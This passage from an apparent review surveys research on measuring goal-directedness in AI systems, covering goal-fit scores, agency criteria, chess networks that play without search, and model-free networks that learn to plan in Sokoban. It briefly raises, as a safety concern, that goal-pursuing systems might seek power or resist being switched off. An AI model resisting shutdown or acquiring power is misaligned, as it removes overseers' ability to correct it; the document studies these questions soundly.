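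The table compares a mouse that turns left whatever it sees with one that plans its way to the food and one that has a cached rule, "turn to the side where the food is". MacDermott and colleagues don't score the first mouse, but its score is easy to work out from the formula.

| Mouse | Food always on the left | Food visibly on either side, half the time each |
|---|---|---|
| Plans its way to the food | 0.69 | 0.69 |
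| Follows the cached rule | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always turns left | 0.69 | 0 |

The mouse that always turns left scores 0 because it goes towards the food on half the trials and away from it on the other half. If a model mouse goes towards the food with probability $p$, the always-left mouse's moves have an average log-probability of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log p + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$ under that model. This is highest at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where it equals $\log \tfrac{1}{2}$. Subtracting the blind guess, which is also $\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, leaves 0.

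When the food is always on the left, all three mice get the highest score, because turning left and going to the food are the same move. When the food moves, the mouse that always turns left scores lower, but the mouse with the cached rule still scores the same as the planner, because the measure depends only on how well a goal predicts the mouse's moves. Anyone who accepts the argument for counting cached policies as goal-directed will want these two mice to score the same.

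For the same reason, the measure is a poor devaluation test. Suppose the food becomes poisonous, so reaching it is now worth −1 and avoiding it is worth 1. A mouse that keeps going to the food would still score 0.69 on the new utility function, because the formula gives the same score to a system that reliably does the worst thing as to one that reliably does the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version that would give −0.69 instead, which would at least distinguish this mouse from one that now stays away.

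### What the measure picks up

The formula also works for long sequences of decisions. MacDermott and colleagues tried it on a four-by-ten grid with a cliff along the top edge. An agent has to get from one top corner to the other without going over the cliff, while a wind sometimes pushes it an extra square towards the edge. The agent's score under the formula fell towards zero as they replaced more of its best moves with random ones.

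The researchers then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. The agent still played perfectly, but its goal-directedness score for that task fell, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies succeed. They also had a neural network search for the utility function that best fit the agent, and the agent's score for that function stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so the goal of reaching just those squares predicted its movements better than the goal it had been given.

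A theorem in the same paper implies that if everything a system does to affect an outcome passes through some intermediate state, the system will appear at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. For instance, a mouse that can only reach its cheese through one door will appear at least as goal-directed towards the door as towards the cheese. This can make means hard to distinguish from ends, and it limits what we can learn from behaviour in one setting about why a system acquires something useful.

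For safety purposes, the score's greatest limitation is that it describes behaviour only in the environment where it was measured. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start leads them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that deliberately changing the environment might separate a system's true goals from goals that merely fitted its earlier behaviour, as moving the food does in the example above.

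Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take another approach. They ask how much more likely a policy would be if someone had drawn a random reward function and solved for it than if someone had drawn the policy itself at random:

$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi = \pi_0 \mid \text{near-optimal for a random reward})}{P(\pi = \pi_0 \mid \text{random policy})}$$

A stricter version uses sparse rewards, where only a few states give any reward, so a good policy has to account for more distant states. Researchers trained a classifier to tell solved policies from random ones in 10,000 small random environments. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in one state, and the second was how many other states it went on to reach. Policies rated as more goal-directed stayed put less and kept more states within reach, which earlier theoretical work had associated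 with power-seeking. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers picked the clues that seemed relevant to them and each environment had only ten states and four actions.

### Is the number about the system at all?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that none of these measures can be objective. Some of their counterexamples are less damaging than they look. In one, a mouse is in a grid without cheese, and in another, it ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. The mouse's choices make no difference to the outcome in either case, so the only model of a mouse pursuing the goal is one that moves at random, and the formula gives every policy a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that when the cheese is missing, 0 is also the highest possible score, so it can't show that the mouse lacks the goal. That is true, but it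 isn't a flaw in the measure, because nothing the mouse does in that grid could be evidence about whether it has the goal.

Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece, any cheese, protein, or an end to its hunger, and its behavior on one grid with one piece of cheese is consistent with all of these goals. Similarly, a goal narrower than the real one better described the agent near the cliff. More varied tests, such as offering the mouse nuts, can rule out some of the candidates, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested.

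The formula is also hard to apply in practice when there are other agents. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that turns away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seriously limits the formula's use, because most real AI systems act among people and other AI systems.

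Attempts to look inside the system instead have had mixed results. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned language models on either sparse or dense feedback, and a classifier could tell from a model's internal activity which kind it had received, even on a different set of maths problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, but a classifier given the raw weights did no better than chance at identifying the task. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal. But the two tasks only involved sorting data points, which is very different from pursuing an outcome, and raw weights are hard to interpret. The result is a warning about one method more than evidence that networks contain no trace of a goal.

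They propose watching systems act in realistic simulations with other agents to see which patterns persist as the constraints change. They still allow measurement, as long as its users state their modelling assumptions. A follower of Dennett could accept their main conclusion, that a score describes how well a model fits a system. A description can depend on an observer's interests and still make predictions that turn out wrong. Leonard Dung takes roughly this position in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, holding that minimal goal-directedness consists of objective patterns in behaviour that an observer can pick out by thinking in terms of goals.

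### Agents without search, and intent without planning

Butlin also asks which systems are agents, and his answer in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* divides systems differently from Shah's. He says an agent must have learned to produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs. The learning process must also have been sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it was influenced by information about how outputs change later inputs and worked to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

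Butlin compares two networks that do little or no reasoning when they respond. AlexNet, from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and its label for one picture had no effect on which picture came next. DQN learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score, and each of its moves changed what appeared on the screen. He counts DQN as an agent but not AlexNet. He thinks that any theory that requires an agent to reason at the moment of action will have trouble explaining the difference.

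A policy remains an agent on this view after engineers freeze it and it stops learning, because its outputs still come from the right kind of history. A network that learned to copy that policy's moves from examples is not an agent, even if it behaves identically. A program that plans with a model supplied by its programmer isn't one either, because it has learned nothing. Applied to TicTacToe, this gives some surprising results:

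| Player | Adjusts if it receives the reversed rule | Agent by Butlin's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax written by a programmer | Yes | No |
| Table copied from minimax | No | No |
| Table learned by trial and error, then frozen | No | Yes |
| Learned model with forward search | Yes | Yes |

Under Butlin's criteria, Shah's clearest case of a goal-directed player is not an agent, but a lookup table with the right history can be one. This makes the criteria a poor guide to what a system will do next. Two tables with the same entries will win and lose the same games, however they were filled in. History can still be useful evidence, because a policy that earned reward across many varied episodes is more likely to choose actions that achieve the rewarded outcome in a new episode. Butlin says his account of goals is not meant to distinguish goal-directed from habitual behaviour.

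Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which search ahead with a model of the environment can do something more demanding, which we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Dung thinks this kind of search amounts only to goal-directed control in the psychologists' sense, and that acting for reasons takes beliefs and probably the ability to reflect on them. But he accepts that a habitual system shows preferences between states of the world, which is a lower level of goal-directedness in his scheme. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) has a stricter requirement for agency itself. It holds that an agent must be able to model what its possible actions would lead to, so a lookup table would not qualify.

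In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) approach a similar question through the law. Some offences, such as fraud, depend on what the actor intended, so a rule that only planners can have intentions would make those laws unenforceable against many AI systems. They start from the legal philosopher Antony Duff's account, in which a person intends an outcome if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This account doesn't explicitly require planning. A reward for the outcome could stand in for wanting it, and training that made the action more likely because it led to the outcome could stand in for the belief.

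They concede that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, since a model-free system can't predict what its action will do. Another test, from Duff, may fit better: a person intends an effect if they would consider the action a failure without it. Many reinforcement learners estimate how much reward to expect from each situation. A sharp fall in that estimate after an action might indicate failure, and Ashton and Franklin suggest a test of this sort, based on disappointment.

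Ashton and Franklin's account covers means as well as ends. If a recommender system trained to keep people engaged can only do so by changing what they like, it may intend that change too. But the system can't identify its own intentions, and an investigator would need a causal analysis of how it learned. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that a model-free system may only count as intentional when considered together with its training environment. If so, intent can't be read from a deployed policy alone, because two systems with the same policy could have different intentions if they learned it in different environments.

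### The three questions for the two players

If a completed row loses its value, the searching player changes its moves as soon as it gets the new rule, while the table player keeps making the same moves.

Within the usual game, both players cope with changed conditions. If someone moves a piece between turns, the searching player works out the best move from the new position and the table player looks it up. They differ only on a larger board, where the table has no entries but the searching player can still work out a move if it has the rules.

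Both also take useful squares when they are available. If the opponent opens in a corner, the centre is the only reply that avoids losing to perfect play, and it lies on four of the eight possible winning lines. The table lists that move, although nothing in it represents why the centre is useful.

Neither the lookup table nor the searching player would try to stop someone from switching it off. Shah treats acquiring power as a consequence of goal-directedness, not part of its definition, and uses shutdown to explain why goal-directedness worries people. A robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so one that pursues coffee may resist being switched off. The searching player pursues a win and responds at once to a change in value, but its model contains only squares and moves, so its search can never include the off switch.

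## Chess networks that play without search

Chess, like Go, has far too many positions for a lookup table, and nearly every game soon reaches a new position. So a chess program that doesn't search is a much better test of what a cached policy can do than the table for noughts and crosses.

### Compressing a search engine into a network

Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, examines many possible sequences of moves before each turn and scores the positions they lead to. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce its play in a network that doesn't search. They took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess, containing about 530 million different positions. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion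 labelled moves and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days.

They then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict one of three things:

- the move that Stockfish rated highest, given the position
- the chance of winning after a move, given the position and the move
- the chance of winning, given the position alone

A short program turns each prediction into a move. If $s$ is the position, $a$ a legal move and $s'$ the position after that move, the three rules are

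$$\hat{a}_{\text{copy}}(s) = \arg\max_a P_\theta(a \mid s)$$

$$\hat{a}_{\text{move value}}(s) = \arg\max_a \hat{Q}_\theta(s, a)$$

$$\hat{a}_{\text{position value}}(s) = \arg\min_a \hat{V}_\theta(s')$$

The last rule takes a minimum because it is the opponent's turn in $s'$, and the player wants the opponent's chances to be low. Only the copying network is fully amortized in Amos's sense. The two value networks learned an approximation of the objective, and a program still has to use that approximation to compare the legal moves.

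The largest network, with 270 million parameters, predicted move values and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers.

Elo ratings measure chess strength, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 10 points in 11 games. In 2024 the network reached 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. They suggest three possible reasons for the gap: people resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups' ratings are hard to compare, and programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

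The network chose each move without memory of its earlier ones, so in an overwhelmingly won position it sometimes switched between different ways of winning and never finished the game. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish pick among the network's top five moves whenever all five had a predicted winning chance above 99%.

### How much strength comes from searching

Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same principles. Both have a policy network that suggests moves and a value network that estimates who will win. In normal use they combine the two in a search made up of simulations, each of which follows promising moves to a new position and scores it. These are the ratings from a tournament between the programs:

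| Engine | Policy network alone | Value network, comparing each legal move | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's. By the usual Elo formula, the searching versions should score about 98% and 96% against their own policy networks. The gap measures how much playing strength comes from computation when choosing a move, beyond what training has cached. AlphaZero took 4.5 milliseconds per move with its policy network alone and 293 milliseconds with full search.

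Part of the gap comes from the value network, which the search uses and the policy network playing alone does not. Picking the legal move that the value network rates highest recovers 215 of AlphaZero's 693 points and 126 of Leela's 566. The gap also doesn't measure whether the policy network pursues a win. The program's moves tend towards checkmate with or without search, and search makes it better at getting there.

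Searchless networks have improved since. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained one on games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself with search. It reached a rating of 2347 with a single pass per move, using about a thirtieth of the computation of the 270-million-parameter network that had reached 2299.

The policy networks in these engines learned to imitate a search, which is a different task from playing well without one. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski tried to correct this mismatch in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (August 2026). They started with a released Leela network rated 2374 and had it play against itself without search, reinforcing moves that improved its chances. The best version gained about 17 rating points, and accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to at most 94.9%. Training lasted only about 2,000 steps, so more might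 help, but so far most of what search contributes has proved hard to cache. Miłosz and colleagues avoid calling any of these networks a "grandmaster" because ratings from online play run well above those from games in person.

### What if losing were the aim?

Suppose someone reverses the aim of chess, as Shah did with his two TicTacToe players, so that the pieces move as before but a player now tries to be checkmated. This is the chess version of outcome devaluation. Ruoss and colleagues did not try it, but their three formulas let us predict most of what would happen.

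A chess engine that searches could keep its search if the aim changed to getting checkmated, but it would need a new evaluation function. Changing the score for checkmate is easy, and the engine would then find any forced loss within reach of its search. But most searches stop long before the game would end, and at that point Stockfish relies on a trained network's cached estimate of who is winning at ordinary chess. Reversing the sign of that estimate would not work if the opponent is also trying to lose. In chess problems called selfmates, White forces an unwilling Black to give checkmate, and often needs many pieces to do so. Being far ahead in material might therefore be an advantage in the reversed game as well.

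Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran into this problem with Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because Black's objective is not checkmate, so for *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* they used a version of Stockfish that supports variants.

The network that copies moves would keep picking strong moves. Its input describes the board, whose turn it is and a few details such as castling rights, but not the aim of the game. Picking its least probable move wouldn't help much, because it was trained only to predict the best move, so it may give both a terrible blunder and a decent second choice a probability near zero. In a comparison of small networks, Ruoss and colleagues found that the copying network's ranking of moves correlated at only 0.116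 with Stockfish's, compared with 0.259 for the network that predicted move values.

A programmer can make the network that predicts move values play for a loss instead of a win, without retraining it, by replacing "max" with "min" in the rule that picks its moves. Suppose the network predicts winning chances of 60%, 20% and 1% for three moves, and the third exposes its king to immediate checkmate. The usual rule picks the first move, and the reversed rule picks the third. An opponent who still wants to win will then deliver the checkmate.

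If the opponent also wants to lose, the same move is useless, because the opponent will decline to give checkmate. The prediction of 1% assumed that both sides would try to win afterwards. That assumption is also wrong about the reversed player, which won't keep defending. Several moves may have predictions close to 0%, and those predictions don't show which move leads most surely to a loss once the player stops defending. The reversed player could drift between ways of losing, much as the original one drifted between ways of winning.

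So the value network passes a limited devaluation test, but only because the program around it changes the aim. This works because the old and new aims lie at opposite ends of the same scale. The network stores no value that a programmer could reverse to produce an aim such as capturing every pawn.

### Looking ahead within a single pass

A network that plays without external search might still do something like search internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela's policy network. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate representation for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can ask which squares it relies on for a decision.

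To test positions where looking ahead would matter, "Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that considers only the current board has little reason to give up the knight. If Leela's network finds the move by looking ahead, it should be using information about h4 before the rook moves there.

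To test this, they changed the board slightly so that a different move was best, then copied the network's internal activity for one square from the altered position into its processing of the original. If the copied activity made the right move less likely, the network had been using information stored on that square. Copying the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

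Two further results support this one. A transformer's attention heads pass information between positions in its input, which here are the squares of the board. One head often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Blocking that connection substantially reduced the probability of the right move in more than 10% of puzzles, a larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together. A simple classifier also predicted the third move's destination from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

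This is strong evidence of look-ahead in difficult tactical positions, but Jenner and colleagues chose the puzzles for that purpose and make no claim about ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternative lines, which they would call search. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

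Internal look-ahead would not help the network pass the devaluation test. The network's input includes the board but not the aim, so if the aim became to lose, the network would still look ahead to the rook's checkmate and play the knight move that leads to it.

### Solutions the network finds and then discards

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's policy network would choose if its processing stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at a middle or late layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", 45.6% of which have solutions ending in checkmate.

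They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles and found that look-ahead worked much as it does in the solved ones. The network could also continue the winning line once someone played the first move for it, giving each of its own later moves a probability above 50%.

A learned bias towards safe play seems to override the solution. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move where the solution is usually a check or a capture. Its later layers give more weight to protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's internal activity at one late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had previously missed and fail 129 it had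 previously solved, so the bias sometimes helps.

Leela's policy network learns to match how often a search visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so training on these positions would have pushed the network toward the solution. But the positions probably never came up in training, and safe play was a good rule for those that did. A driver makes a similar mistake when he works out the way to a new office and then takes his usual turn.

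These experiments support a bias towards safety as a main cause, but they don't show how the network implements this bias, and Sandmann and colleagues ran the causal tests on only one network. They still show that finding a planning process inside a network is not enough to predict what it will do, because a cached preference can determine the final move.

### Do cached policies stay close to past behaviour?

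Millidge predicts in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* that a cached policy's behaviour out of distribution is "likely to concentrate around previous behaviour". A direct optimizer with enough computation can depart from its past behaviour without limit. If he is right, cached policies should be easier to predict before deployment, and probably safer.

Mészáros and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's moves. They excluded from the training data every position in which one side had more pieces of one kind than it starts with, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on these excluded kinds of position, on shuffled starting positions and on boards with up to 15 white knights. The network could choose illegal moves.

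| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Three to 15 white knights, plus rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

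The puzzles are the fairest test of move quality because each has one clearly best move. On them, the network did almost as well with the kinds of position removed from its training data as with ordinary ones. Its lower agreement with Stockfish elsewhere is harder to interpret, because a player with three queens may have many winning moves, and choosing a different one from Stockfish isn't necessarily a mistake. On the boards full of knights, the network nearly always made legal moves but showed almost no sign of good strategy. In full games from shuffled starting positions, it was weaker than engines that search.

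These results fit Millidge's prediction fairly well. The network kept to the kind of move it had learned, and its play got worse as the boards became stranger. The forgotten puzzles also fit, since a preference that suited the training positions carried over to positions where it was wrong. The self-play experiments of Miłosz and colleagues fit as well. In 390 positions where the original network had given the solution a probability below 5%, their two best training methods never recovered the solution. Self-play reinforces only moves that the policy tries, so it mostly promoted moves that were already close to the top.

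But "previous behaviour" can mean the same moves or the same result. On the removed kinds of puzzle, the network found winning moves in positions unlike any in its training, so its tendency to win stayed constant. That kind of consistency offers little reassurance to someone worried about the outcomes a system will bring about, because a policy could produce an unwanted outcome in new situations just as reliably.

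The prediction also does worse for networks that learn values. Ruoss and colleagues normally let their programs consider only legal moves. When they removed this restriction, the top choice was legal in 99.5% of ordinary test positions for the network that copied moves, but in only 0.5% for the network that predicted move values. Training had never adjusted the second network's predictions for illegal moves, so some were high by accident, and picking the highest value selects those errors. Millidge counts learned value functions as amortized, yet choosing the action with the highest learned value can produce behaviour very different from past behaviour.

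He also tentatively doubted that powerful direct optimizers would form inside networks like these, because a single pass has a fixed length and tree search needs many repeated steps. Leela's look-ahead shows that a fixed pass allows some planning. Adding an external search gains 566 points, which suggests that the pass allows much less planning than a real search does.

### The three questions for the chess players

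If winning is no longer the goal, the network that copies moves keeps playing to win. The network that predicts move values can play to lose as soon as someone changes the rule that picks its moves, but its predictions will be misleading if the opponent is also trying to lose. A chess engine that searches can adapt as far ahead as it searches, but it needs a new way to evaluate positions beyond that.

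All of them cope well with changed conditions as long as the game is ordinary chess. They can win from positions nobody has played before, against opponents who are trying to stop them. The copying network also copes with some boards that its training excluded, but it gets worse on very strange ones.

In chess, too, some means serve many outcomes. Extra pieces and a safe king help with almost any plan, and networks that play well generally look after both. Their outputs are only chess moves, so they can't acquire anything beyond the board. In the forgotten puzzles, however, Leela's network tends to play safe even when a sacrifice would win and its own look-ahead has found it. A policy can therefore hold on to generally useful means, much as an animal keeps up a habit, even when the outcome they usually serve requires giving them up.

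## Networks that learned to plan without being given a planner

The chess networks, including the one that looks a few moves ahead, learned from programs that search. Two other networks learned by model-free reinforcement learning, with no planner to copy, yet both came to behave as though they planned.

"Model-free" here describes how reward changes a network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. It doesn't limit what the trained network can compute. If comparing plans earns more reward than reacting to the board, training can favour weights that make the network compare plans. This would be surprising if "model-free" meant "habitual", as it roughly does in Daw and colleagues' account of the rat.

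### A puzzle with no undo

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player has to push boxes onto marked target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on levels with four boxes. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step.

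The network takes in a picture of the board and outputs a move. It has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board, so every square has its own place in the memory. Before each move it runs the same computation three times:

$$s_t = f_\theta\big(f_\theta\big(f_\theta(s_{t-1}, i_t),\, i_t\big),\, i_t\big)$$

Here $i_t$ is the encoded board at step $t$, $s_t$ is the memory after that step and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Each run is called a tick. The memory carries over from one move to the next, so the network can continue an unfinished computation. The design includes no component for predicting the next board or comparing sequences of moves.

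After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of a separate set of test levels. Networks with built-in planning did worse. One that simulates future moves solved 84%, and one structured like a search tree solved 57%.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and benefit from extra time to think. When they tested the network with seven boxes, its performance dropped by 3.5%, compared with 34% for an earlier network that simulates future moves. When they trained it on just 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. The difference was 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer and one tick.

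To test the effect of thinking time, researchers stopped the network from moving for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports a similar figure of 4.7%. Looking again at an unchanged board provides no new information, so a policy that only mapped each board to a move would have gained nothing from the wait.

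This is good evidence that the network computes something over several ticks, but the computation might not be planning. A rule of thumb that passes information from each square to its neighbours would also need several ticks to get that information across the board.

### Reading a plan out of the network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets those plans influence its actions.

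They began by checking whether the network's memory contains its future moves. For every square, they asked from which direction the keeper would next step onto it, and in which direction the keeper would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. To read these answers from the memory, they trained linear probes, which compute a score for each answer $k$:

$$l_k = w_k^\top g$$

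where $g$ is the list of 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square, and $w_k$ is a list of 32 weights. The probe gives the answer with the highest score. With five answers it has only 160 weights, far too few to work out a route by itself. Probes that read the network's memory did much better than probes that read the board directly, so the network had already done most of the work.

When the probes' outputs are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with a mistake or two. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports a more direct version of this finding, that many of the network's channels (the separate numbers it keeps for each square) represent its tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later.

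The arrows change from tick to tick. In one level, the first plan is for the keeper to push a box down a corridor, the shortest way to a target. But the box would block the corridor and cut the keeper off from another box and its target. Over the following ticks, the arrows shift to a longer route that leaves the corridor open. In another level, the plan at first has two boxes going to the same target, then changes to reroute the one that could go elsewhere.

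The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several grow at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to parallel bidirectional search, which can take much less computation than searching in one direction. If there are three ways to continue at each step of a ten-step route, a forward search checks up to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ routes. Two searches that meet in the middle check only about $2 \times 3^5 = 486$ half-routes.

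Plans also improve with time. Bush and colleagues held the keeper still for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and the decoded plan matched the keeper's later behaviour better over those ticks. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less direct, because it comes from examples in levels that the researchers built to make plans easy to see, and a network might revise a bad route without predicting where it leads.

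### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

A plan in memory might still have no effect on what the network does, as with the winning moves that Leela's network found and then discarded. Bush and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the plan would change the network's behavior. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the weights for the correct direction to the memory at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with weights from random probes.

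| What the researchers changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Keeper's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These results are the strongest evidence that the plans control behaviour. Among copies of the network saved during its first 50 million training steps, those whose memory held clearer plans tended to gain more from extra thinking time, as one would expect if the network uses that time to plan.

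The main experiments concern one network and one game. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network without recurrent memory, and preliminary results from a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any environment. In Sokoban, at least, model-free training has produced a policy that does much of its computation when it chooses an action.

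### A frozen network that keeps learning

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, describe a network that learns after its weights have stopped changing. The network has a memory, and its inputs include its last action and the reward that followed. They trained it with a model-free method on many problems with two options, each rewarded with a different probability. Then they froze the weights and gave it new problems. The network tried both options and gradually settled on the better one. It must have tracked the results in its memory, since nothing else could change.

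To find out what kind of learner training had produced, they used the two-step task, which psychologists designed to tell model-based from model-free learning. In the original version, which *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes, people make two choices on each trial, and the chances of reward drift over time. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version with one choice:

1. The player chooses left or right.
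2. Left leads to a red room 80% of the time and to a blue room 20% of the time. Right does the reverse.
3. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Before each trial there is a 2.5% chance that the rooms swap.

Suppose a player that doesn't know which room is better chooses left. A rare transition takes it to the blue room, where it gets a reward. What should it choose next?

A model-free learner credits the action it took. If left and right both start with a stored value of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5, a reward of 1 after choosing left raises the value of left to 0.75. Right stays at 0.5, so the learner chooses left again.

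A model-based learner credits the blue room. The reward raises the probability that blue is the better room from 50% to 90%. Ignoring the small chance of a swap, the chance of reward is now $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ in the blue room and 0.18 in the red one. The two choices are therefore worth

$$Q(\text{left}) = 0.8 \times 0.18 + 0.2 \times 0.82 \approx 0.31$$

$$Q(\text{right}) = 0.8 \times 0.82 + 0.2 \times 0.18 \approx 0.69$$

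so it switches to right, even though left has just paid off. After a common transition and a reward, both learners would repeat their choice, which is why the rare transitions are so informative.

Wang and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 more episodes. It behaved like the model-based learner, as rats do in the same task. Wang and colleagues also compared its prediction errors (the gaps between the reward it expected and what it got) with those of the two kinds of learner. The model-based learner's errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors, and the model-free learner's errors accounted for almost none of the variation beyond that.

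They suggest that the brain may work similarly, with the chemical messenger dopamine slowly training the prefrontal cortex by a model-free method until the cortex can learn quickly by itself. On this view, the brain's model-based controller could be a product of model-free learning. Experiments on mice offer some support. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* reports that mice needed changes in the connections between cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, to get better at learning across sessions. Once expert, the mice could learn from trial to trial without such changes.

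### A plan or a sophisticated habit?

The two-step task is less decisive than it looks. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed in simulations that model-free strategies can look like model-based ones under some conditions. One such strategy relies on the task having only two hidden states, one where the red room is better and one where the blue room is. A player can guess the current state from recent rewards and store a response to each, such as "when blue is better, go right". After the reward in the blue room, this player also switches to right, but without working out where right leads.

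Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained networks on the two-stage task to see which strategy they learn. The model-based and hidden-state strategies both fitted the networks' behaviour well overall, but only the hidden-state strategy matched their choice probabilities from trial to trial, and networks came closer to it with more training. The report is a short conference abstract that omits much of the detail, but the result fits the idea that training caches whatever it can. With only two states to tell apart, using a cached response to each takes less computation than looking ahead every time.

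So a network with frozen weights can respond sensibly to a reward by switching away from the action that preceded it, and this may still be something like a habit. Unlike the rat's habit, which is tied to a chamber it can see, the network's is tied to a state it infers.

### A new route or a new goal

Both networks find new ways to reach the same goal rather than taking up a new one. When Bush and colleagues made walls appear in the middle of a level, the Sokoban network planned new routes for its boxes, still aiming to get them onto targets. Wang and colleagues' network changes its choice when the better room changes, but it still aims for reward.

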